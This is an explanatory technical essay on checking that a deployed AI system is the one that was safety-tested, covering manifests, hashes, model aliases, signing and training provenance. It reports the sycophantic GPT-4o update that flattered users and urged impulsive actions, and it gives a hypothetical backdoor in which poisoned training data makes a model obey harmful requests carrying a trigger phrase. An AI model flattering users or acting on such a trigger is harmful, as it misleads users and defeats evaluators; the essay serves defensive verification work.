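# Verifying that a deployed AI system matches the one that was evaluated

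## What it means for a deployed system to match the one evaluated

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests the system for safety. Testers ask for help with weapons or fraud, try to talk the system out of its refusals, and count the harmful answers. The company publishes the results, and regulators, business customers and ordinary users rely on them. They can do so only if the deployed system is the one the testers examined.

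Engineers solved this problem for ordinary software long ago. Auditors of a router's software name the exact file they examined, and the router's owner can check whether the router holds the same file. Outsiders have no file to check for most large AI systems, because a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the system on its own computers and people reach it over the internet under a model name, such as GPT-4o. As Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, that name directs each request to a service whose parts the provider combines at that moment and changes on its own schedule.

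### What lies behind a model name

Such a service is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine those calculations. A hypothetical company's assistant runs on a model with 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The company has added a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, and a safety classifier, a smaller model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The assistant also has tools for searching the web and running short pieces of code. Before release, testers sent it 1,000 requests and got no harmful answers.

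Everything that can affect the assistant's behaviour belongs to its *configuration*. The layers are these:

- Weights. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, alters them. The file can keep its size and its name.
- Numerical precision. To save memory and cost, providers often store the weights with fewer bits, which engineers call *quantization*. At 4 bits per weight the invented model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35, and its calculations come out slightly different. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found two hosting companies serving the same openly published weights: one stated a 4-bit format and the other disclosed nothing about precision.
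- Prompts. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests afterwards included one with a 3 percent drop, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company removed the line on 20 April.
- Safety classifiers. A stricter or looser threshold changes which answers reach the user, even if the main model stays as it was.
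- Tools and retrieval. Retrieval software looks up documents and places them in front of the model, so a new document collection can produce new answers.
- Sampling settings. These govern how the software picks a word from the model's list of likely ones. Some models have a related setting for how long they reason before they answer. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and went back on 7 April, after users complained.
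- Serving software and hardware. In 2025 a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, affected answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.
- Routing. Software decides which group of servers handles a request. A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of 31 August 2025, as InfoQ (2025) reported from Anthropic's own account.

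Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the compiler and routing faults, along with a third, to infrastructure rather than the model's weights. In the spring of 2026, another problem outside the weights affected Claude Code and two related products but not the direct programming interface. A tester using that interface would have found nothing wrong, while a programmer using Claude Code got worse work under the same model name. Such cases support the advice in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) to evaluate the complete configuration the provider will deploy, since stored memory, tool rules and workflows can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

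### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, the weights did change. OpenAI began rolling out a retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

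OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a different system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people who asked the same question at the same time could presumably reach different versions. A researcher who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier had no way to know whether the findings still applied. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not proactively announced it. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.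 Abraham and Bucknall use the term *silent update* for a change in behaviour without a public notice that ties it to a named version and a date. Their definition includes undisclosed changes to a classifier or to routing.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company released it. OpenAI therefore knew which model it was serving, but its tests had missed the fault. The outside researchers, by contrast, may have had perfectly good tests, but the model had changed.

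### Two claims in one sentence

Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish these two kinds of failure. The sentence "this system is safe" contains two claims. The first is that testers examined some configuration and found it safe. The second is that people who now use the system under this name reach that configuration. Better tests strengthen only the first claim, because the second depends entirely on how the name connects to what is running.

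An identifier, such as a name, a version number or a file's hash, is a *stable reference* within a given context if it refers to the same configuration every time anyone uses it there. The context may be a period, a country, a group of users or some combination of them. In symbols, identifier i is stable over a context C if r(i; c), the configuration it refers to on occasion c, is the same for every c in C. For example, a model name could be stable for one customer over one afternoon but unstable across a year.

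A safety claim is *bound* if its identifier leads to an actual configuration and stays stable throughout the context in which people intend to use the claim. An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration the testers saw, but nobody can later use the identifier to find that configuration and check. Public model names often fall short of this standard even without deceit. Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the ordinary case: providers improve safeguards, shift load between machines, try a change on some users first, or run different versions in different countries.

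A *hash* is a much firmer reference. It is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the file changes. The invented company could calculate a 32-byte hash of its 140 GB of weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights could repeat the calculation and compare the results. A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular secret key vouched for the file. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, which needs its own hash, and a signature doesn't show that a model is safe. Remote users also never see the file, so they can't compute its hash. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the served system is the one in the safety documents.

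### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence for the two claims comes from different places and holds for different lengths of time.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows | When it was true | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system was built (construction-time properties): training records, signed lists of data and earlier models | What went into the weights and what the developer did to them | During construction; it remains true of those weights | Whether the servers now hold those weights, or how the finished system behaves |
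| What is running now (runtime state): server records, signed reports from the hardware | Which weights, prompts and software a particular machine has loaded | At the moment of the report | Whether the loaded system is safe, or what its training data contained |
| How a tested configuration behaved (measured assurance): test results | How often that configuration gave harmful answers to those requests | During the test | How it behaves on very different requests, or whether users reach it today |

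Each kind can be sound while the other two fail. Suppose the invented company has honest and complete records showing that it kept laboratory instructions for growing pathogens out of the training data. A routing mistake then sends a tenth of its users to an older model that isn't listed in the operator's server records. The program that graded the 1,000 test answers also had a bug that marked harmful answers as refusals. The training records are still correct, but some users never reach the model they describe, and nobody has tested that model properly.

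Suppose the hardware reports are accurate and every server has loaded exactly the approved files, but a contractor had slipped examples into the training data that make the model obey harmful requests containing a certain phrase. The training records omit these examples. None of the 1,000 test requests contained the phrase, so the clean result was no evidence that the model lacked this fault. Users get the same system the company approved, with the fault still in it.

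In a third version, the company ran and graded the tests properly on Tuesday. On Wednesday an engineer switched off the safety classifier to speed up replies, but the operator's server records still list it as active. The company has also lost its records of the training data. Tuesday's result is still valid for the configuration tested that day.

It is easy to confuse one kind of match with another because some of the evidence looks so solid. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with confidential research data, warns that signed hardware reports can show that the specified code ran, but not whether that code enforced the right rules on disclosure. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly notes that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, purpose and test results, carry no cryptographic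 guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. Even a perfect check of what a system is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a tester can turn a count of failures into a probability only if the requests are independent draws from the mix that users actually send, the grader judges correctly, and the configuration stays fixed. Under those conditions, finding no harmful answers in 1,000 requests supports a harmful-answer rate below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a system with a rate of 0.3 percent would pass all 1,000 only about one time in twenty. Safety testers often choose difficult requests on purpose, and then the figure does not apply to everyday use. A new grader or a new definition of harm can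 also change the score even if the system has not changed.

### Identity, equivalence and safety

People who ask whether a system is "still the same" may have any of three things in mind.

Exact identity means that every component of the configuration is the same, which can be established by comparing hashes and settings. Hardly any large service would meet this standard if it were taken literally, because large services spread requests over many machines, often of different types. Ristea and Mavroudis allow for minor differences, since they call a reference unstable only when it leads to *materially* different configurations. Someone then has to decide which differences are material, preferably before the tests begin. The compiler fault of 2025 is a good reason to count differences in hardware and serving software as material.

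Equivalent behaviour is a looser standard. Two configurations are equivalent if they respond alike, within some tolerance, over some range of requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure of the difference between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome that a version produces for it, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. If the invented company installs a new classifier and the assistant now declines 30 of 1,000 ordinary requests that it used to answer, D is 0.03. As *RADE* notes, this is not necessarily a failure, because an update may improve outcomes. The comparison identifies the 30 requests for the company to review. D does not measure changes in the content of an answer, so it does not rise if both versions answer a request but only the new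 one gives dangerous advice.

Continued safety means that the harm a system does stays within the limit that its users or regulators have set. A system can become less safe even if nobody changes it. For example, someone may publish a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals. A different group of users can have the same effect. Zhao observes that two people who run exactly the same program may meet failures at very different rates, because they ask it for different things. So even with a perfect identity check, an old test result still applies only to the kinds of use that the test represented.

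A new version can also be safer than the one the testers evaluated and still not match it. If the invented company fine-tunes its model to refuse more dangerous requests, it may have good grounds to expect an improvement, but the clean result on 1,000 requests came from the old weights. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence whenever the tested build changes materially, and that evidence about an earlier model does not apply by default. The company can reuse its test requests and grading rules, but it has to run the test again before it quotes a figure for the new model.

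## Recording exactly which system was evaluated

A company can repeat a test, or compare a later system with the tested one, only if it kept an exact record of what it tested. This record, the *manifest*, lists every component of a configuration with a hash or an exact setting for each. The company should write it before testing starts, because someone who reconstructs it later has to rely on memory and on settings pages that colleagues may have edited since. A routine upgrade during testing would also mean that some results came from one system and some from another. The company therefore freezes the configuration, writes the manifest, runs the tests and computes the hashes again. If any hash has changed, the company has to work out which results came from which configuration.

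### The fields of a manifest

A manifest for the invented assistant could have eight entries:

| Component | What to record | The invented company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, and the number format | 32 files, 16-bit |
| Tokenizer, which divides text into word fragments | A hash of the file | One file |
| System prompt | The exact text, with every space and line break | One file, no variable parts |
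| Safety classifier | A hash of its weights, its version and its blocking threshold | Version 3, blocks at a score of 0.80 |
| Tools | The description that the model reads, the version of the code, and the permissions | Web search; code runner with a 10-second limit |
| Sampling settings | Every value, including the defaults | Temperature 0.7, answers of up to 2,000 word fragments |
| Serving software and hardware | A build identifier, a hash of the built program, the compiler version and the chip model | Build 4127, one type of chip |
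| Routing | The rules, and every model to which they can send a request | One group of servers, no substitute model |

Many products assemble the system prompt separately for each request, inserting details such as the date or the user's country, so the company has to record the template and the program that fills it in. A classifier's entry needs its threshold as well as its version, because the same classifier file will block a request that scores 0.85 if the threshold is 0.80 and allow it if the threshold is 0.90. If the company plans to serve the model at 4 bits per weight, it should convert the weights first, then hash and test the converted files, because a hash of the 16-bit original would identify a model that no user reaches.

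Serving software needs the most care to record. Programmers usually keep source code in Git, a system that stores every past version. Ristea and Mavroudis compare the ways of referring to a version in Git. A branch name, such as "main", is designed to move to newer code. A tag, such as "release 2.1", is meant to stay fixed, but someone can move or delete it. Only the commit hash, which Git calculates from the content, always refers to the same code. The same source code can still produce a different program when an engineer builds it with another compiler or with newer versions of the packages it depends on. A lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, removes part of this uncertainty, and a hash of the finished program removes the rest. The compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 is a reason to record the compiler separately.

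### Combining the hashes in a tree

Eight entries and dozens of files are awkward to quote in a test report. A hash tree reduces them to one short value.

Suppose the 140 GB of weights come in 32 files of about 4.4 GB each. The company runs every file through SHA-256, a widely used hash function. At one gigabyte per second, this takes under two and a half minutes. A program then joins the first two hashes end to end and hashes the result, does the same with the next two, and so on. Repeating this reduces the 32 hashes to 16, then 8, 4, 2 and finally one, called W, which depends on every bit of the weights.

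The other components give seven more hashes: K for the tokenizer, P for the system prompt, C for the classifier, T for the tools, S for the sampling settings, B for the serving software and hardware, and R for the routing rules. The top hash is

M = H(W ‖ K ‖ P ‖ C ‖ T ‖ S ‖ B ‖ R)

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining end to end. The company can print M beside every test result, and sign it to show who issued it.

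Suppose an engineer mistypes one letter in the system prompt, and "do not run code that deletes files" becomes "do now run code that deletes files". Even a change this small gives an entirely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end it begins ef537f25. So P changes, and M changes too, because P is part of the input to the last step. The other seven hashes stay the same, so the company can see that only the prompt differs without reading through 140 GB of weights.

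A stray space at the end of the prompt would change M just as much, so someone still has to inspect the component to judge whether the change matters.

The tree also lets the company show an auditor one component and keep the others private. To show the prompt, for example, the company hands over its text and the seven other hashes. The auditor hashes the text, joins the eight values and checks that the result is M. But short entries are easy to guess. An outsider who saw S could hash each plausible combination of temperature and answer length until one matched. To prevent this, the company needs to add a long random string to each short entry before hashing it.

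### Components held by someone else

The company can hash its code runner, which is a program on its own servers. It can't hash the search engine that its web search tool queries, because another company operates it. The hash of the code that sends the queries stays the same when the search engine adds or drops pages or changes its ranking. If the company repeated the 1,000 test requests a week later, the model might read different pages and give different answers, even though M had not changed.

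Routing rules and safety filters can also be outside the company's control. A cloud host may split traffic by its own rules. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. A business that moved its assistant from OpenAI to Azure could get different behaviour without changing any of its own files.

For such components, the manifest should name the operator, give any version number the operator reports, record the test dates, and mark the entry as not pinned. Without that mark, most readers would assume that a hash listed under "web search" covered the search engine. The company can also save everything the search tool returned during testing. A later tester can then feed the saved pages to the model again, which rules out the search engine as a cause of any difference in results. This replay doesn't show what the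 live search engine would return at the time of the later test.

The largest gap of this sort is often the model itself. The invented company has its own copy of the weights, but many businesses build their assistants on a model they rent over the internet, and they can enter only its name in the first line of the manifest.

### Aliases and snapshots

A model name can be an *alias*, which the provider may point to a different model at any time, or a *snapshot*, one fixed version that is not supposed to change. One well-documented alias is deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the name pointed to V2-0517 in May 2024 and to V3.2 in December 2025. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases under that name in those nineteen months. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched the name to V4-Flash and announced that it would stop working on 24 July.

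Two of the changes came a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025. Others made a large difference to test results. DeepSeek reported that its March 2025 upgrade raised the score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 39.6 to 59.4. A researcher who reported a result for "deepseek-chat" without a date could have tested the model from before or after that upgrade. DeepSeek published each change with its date, so a researcher who recorded the test date can look up which model answered.

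A model name that includes a version number may not refer to a fixed snapshot. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash with a retrained one of the same size and design. On 10 September, it retired that model too and temporarily sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. Anthropic, however, has used names without dates for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 models, as Abraham and Bucknall report. A tester has to check the provider's documentation to find out whether a name is an alias, and has to trust that the provider's information is accurate.

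### The system_fingerprint study

OpenAI offers aliases such as gpt-4o alongside dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. One of its older programming interfaces also returns a short code with each answer, the *system_fingerprint*, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. If the code stayed constant for a dated snapshot, testers could record it in their manifests.

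Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether it does. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent batches of 100 identical requests to six OpenAI model names, for a total of 11,600 requests to each. They used one prompt, one account and one network address throughout, fixed the random seed, and set the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely word each time. Because they held everything on their side constant, any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

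| Model name | Alias or snapshot | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even for the model name with the most consistent codes, two random answers would have the same code less than one time in five. The codes still hold some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation of which snapshot the alias pointed to at the time. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name.

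Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code cannot serve as a stable reference, and the figures are enough to establish that. They also treat the changing codes as a sign that the configuration itself keeps changing, which is probably right if the configuration includes servers and software. OpenAI has not published what goes into the code, so a new value might mean new weights, or that another group of servers with the same weights handled the request. Because the study does not compare the answers, it does not prove that the system's behaviour changed when the code did. Even a constant code would not have ruled out a change in behaviour, since no outsider knows whether, say, a new safety classifier would alter the code.

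OpenAI has marked the code as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and has left it out of its newer interface. A tester who rents a model can still save the model's exact name, the time of each request, any codes returned and the full answers. A later investigator can use these records for comparison, although they do not establish exactly which system ran.

### Names built from hashes

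Replicate, which runs other developers' models on its servers, has a firmer system. According to its documentation page *Model versions*, changes to a model appear as new versions. Abraham and Bucknall report that each version's identifier is a hash of its content and that customers can still call old versions by their hashes. They found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host they examined.

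A tester can copy such a hash into a manifest and request the same version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall write that the tester can also verify that the served files are bit-identical to the tested ones. That seems too strong for customers who only send requests over the internet, since they have no files to hash and still rely on Replicate to run the requested version. The content hash is still a large improvement on deepseek-chat, and it shows that a commercial service can offer fixed references.

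### Testing one version and releasing another

A complete manifest describes the system the testers used, but the company may release a different one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Testers soon noticed that this was not the version Meta had released, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the tested version was labeled as optimized for conversation.

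The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop in rank exaggerates the difference, because many models on the site have nearly equal scores. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preference, and promised to revise the site's policies. With a published hash of the tested weights, anyone could have checked on the first day whether the files they had downloaded were the same.

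OpenAI was more open about a similar difference. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview solved 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview.

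ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a score. Unlike the preview, the released model could read images and had been trained further for chat and other products. It also had less computing time for each problem. The preview had been trained on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not trained the released model on it directly. Because the models differed in all these ways, we cannot tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

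### Picking the best of several versions

Developers often finish training with several candidate models. If they choose one by test score and publish that score, it will tend to be too high, even if they release exactly the version they tested.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticize. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the run-up to Llama 4, and that the site allowed some providers to publish only the score they liked best. A measured score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and on which questions they asked. If s₁ to s_N are the measured scores of N comparable variants, then

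E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

where E is the average over many repetitions and s_k is the score of any single variant. The provider with the most attempts gets the most help from luck. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models stood between them in the ranking.

Safety tests have the same weakness. Suppose the invented company has five candidate snapshots, each with a harmful-answer rate of 0.3 percent and so about a 5 percent chance of a clean result on the 1,000 requests. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one snapshot gets a clean result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The company could release that snapshot and truthfully report a clean test, although the snapshot is no safer than the other four. It can avoid this error by choosing a snapshot with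 one set of requests and then testing that snapshot on a fresh set.

### What system cards identify

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with major models, differ in how precisely they identify the tested system. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers could call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that links the results to that or any other dated snapshot. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro likewise uses the name of a model family.

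Of the nine providers compared, only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that customers could call. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they do not show how capable the released model is. They may still be useful as a warning, since picking the highest score tends to overstate a danger.

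### When testing a variant is justified

A company can have good reasons to test a variant of the system instead of the release. Expert testers may need weeks, and if they wait for the final weights, the company may learn of a problem too late to retrain the model. Testing a version without the safety classifier shows what the model would do for someone who bypassed it. The company then needs a separate manifest for the variant and an argument for what the variant's results show about the release.

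The argument is simplest for a missing classifier. Suppose the invented company switches the classifier off and gets 12 harmful answers to 1,000 requests. If the classifier can only block answers, every harmful answer from the complete system is one that the model would also have given with the classifier off. On the same mix of requests, the rates of harmful answers must therefore satisfy

p_release ≤ p_variant

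and the rate without the classifier is a ceiling. The argument fails if the released system does more than block, for instance if it passes blocked requests to a second model that the testers never saw. It doesn't work in the other direction either: a clean test with the classifier on reveals little about the model with the classifier off.

Refusals that the developer has trained into the weights are harder to remove because removing them takes further training. That training can also make the model worse at the dangerous task, so a low score might reflect the damage. The company should check that the retrained variant still does as well as the release on ordinary technical questions before it treats a low score as evidence that the release lacks the dangerous capability.

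Tests of an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, don't set an upper limit on the final model's harmful behavior, because later training can add abilities or weaken refusals. The company can list the training that took place after the checkpoint, then run its cheap tests on both versions. If the checkpoint gave no harmful answers to the 1,000 requests and the final model gives nine, the experts' findings on the checkpoint are a poor guide to the release. If neither version gives harmful answers, the company has some reason to rely on those findings, but only for the sorts of request in the set. Standard tests can miss other problems, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o. The company should decide before it sees the final results how large a difference would send the model back to the experts.

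When testers evaluate several snapshots of a model, the highest score is an upper limit on the released model's measured score if the release was one of those snapshots and was given the same test. If the developer trained the model further after the last snapshot, the released model could score higher than any version the testers saw.

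## Establishing how the system was built

A manifest identifies the files that testers examined, but a hash doesn't record where a file came from. The invented company might have trained its 32 weight files itself, or an employee might have downloaded them from a stranger. *Provenance* is the record of who made each file, from which inputs and by which process.

Suppose the company took a base model from another developer and fine-tuned it on 50,000 conversations from a contractor. Its provenance could consist of three signed statements:

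- The base developer states that it trained a model whose files have the combined hash A, and lists the data and code it used.
- The contractor states that its staff wrote the dataset with the hash D.
- The company states that it ran a particular training program on A and D and obtained W, the hash of the weights in its manifest.

The hashes link the statements, so an auditor who starts from the tested weights can look up W, find A and D among its inputs, and follow A back to the base developer's data. But a signature shows only who vouched for a statement. If the contractor's staff had a language model write half of the conversations, the contractor's statement would be false, but every hash would still match.

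### Signing a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a small signature file that travels alongside the model and covers all of its files at once. The free program in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) produces that file as follows:

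1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into an *in-toto statement*. In-toto is a standard format for claims about how people produced software. Each statement has a subject (the files), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself).
3. An employee logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that ties a new, single-use key to that account for a few minutes. The company can use a long-lived key of its own instead, but then it has to guard it.
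4. The program signs the statement, and Sigstore enters the event in a public transparency log, to which it can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove them.

A customer uses the same program to verify the download. It checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. The customer also has to tell the program whose signature to expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can alter the weights and validly sign them under their own name.

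A thief who takes over the company's account can sign a model under the company's name, but the company can discover this by watching the log for signatures it did not make. A company could also sign two different models under one product name and log both, so the public log does not ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google, which helped write the program, claims it does. Customers who want the evaluated model have to compare the hashes of the model they receive with those in the test report.

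A signature also protects only the files the signer included. Many publishers sign the weights but not the templates that format a user's input for the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these unsigned files. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the operator checks it before use. The invented company keeps its system prompt and classifier outside the model folder, so it should sign the full manifest as well.

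Some large publishers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue. Its worked example is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained by Meta. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they are the ones Meta released. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing standard, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it.

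Fewer operators check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. In its usual set-up, KServe downloads the weights each time a server starts, without verifying them. Speed does not justify skipping the check, because Kliukovkin found that hashing the files during the download adds less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53 percent. He has proposed the check to KServe's developers, who were still reviewing it when he wrote.

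### Recording the process

The signing program's statement lists the model's files and their hashes. It could also include a description of the model, but Sigstore has left that for future work. A customer therefore learns who signed the weights but not how they were made.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for that missing part. Its provenance records name the system that built a file, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the inputs, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains. Four levels, which SLSA's *Build* sets out, indicate how hard the record is to falsify. Programmers devised them for ordinary software, but they carry over to a training run:

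| Level | Requirement | What it guards against | The invented company's fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Nobody recorded the run |
| L1 | A record of how the file was built | Mistakes, missing documentation | The training script writes a list of its inputs, which an employee could edit later |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | The cloud service that runs the job signs the list |
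| L3 | A hardened platform | Tampering during the build | The service also keeps its signing key out of the training program's reach |

Even at L3, the record covers only what the platform could observe. It can contain the hash of the contractor's dataset, but it can't show who wrote the conversations. The use of SLSA for models is at an early stage. Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA records for models trained on GitHub's or Google's cloud services.

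An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of everything that went into a model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were first used for ordinary software. IBM has published such data for Granite 4.0 in machine-readable form, and calls it a first step towards a full bill of materials. The inventory itself needs to be signed, because otherwise an attacker can change a component and its listed checksum together. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out this weakness in version 2.3 of SPDX, whose files are unsigned.

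*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining these tools. The developer would sign in-toto statements about the data, code, settings and random seeds of each training run, and attach a CycloneDX inventory to each release. A program at the customer's end would then admit the model, block it or hold it for human review. The proposal has no test results yet.

### From signed weights to a converted copy

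People who run models on their own computers often use a quantized copy of the signed weights, usually made and uploaded by someone unconnected with the developer. The developer's signature does not cover the new file. The uploader can sign it, but a dishonest uploader can just as easily sign a sabotaged file.

An outsider could check a converted file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. None of the 198 collections with a suitable file recorded enough about the software build for an outsider to repeat the conversion.

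Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections whose publisher had disclosed more than most. They could reproduce one from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. The details were the number format for each group of weights and a compiler setting that determines whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A publisher could easily disclose both, since the first is a list of a few hundred labels and the second is a single setting. If the invented company ever serves a 4-bit model, it should add a fourth statement to its chain giving both details.

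### Checking that the training happened as recorded

A company that trained on forbidden data can leave that data out of its signed list of inputs, so an auditor needs evidence that the listed inputs produced the model's weights.

A model's weights are not much help in establishing how it was built. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tried to infer simple facts about training data from a model's weights, such as the proportion of women in a set of hand X-rays. They trained many models on data with known proportions, then trained a classifier to tell those models apart. The classifier's error rates could be unacceptably high, so they added a slower cryptographic check for doubtful cases.

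The company can provide better evidence by training the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that can sign a report of what it computed. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a report to tie the hash of the finished model to the dataset and the training settings. Anyone relying on the report has to trust the chip's manufacturer. For facts that no computation can establish, such as who collected the data, the scheme uses certificates from outside organizations.

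#### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can check a training run without special hardware by repeating parts of it. Training consists of many steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly in response to a batch of data. Suppose the company divides its run into 10,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. It gives the auditor the hashes of all the checkpoints and of the data in each segment. The auditor chooses some segments at random only after receiving the hashes, because a company that knew the choice beforehand could prepare those segments honestly and invent the rest. For each chosen segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it, runs the listed data through the training program and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

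If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

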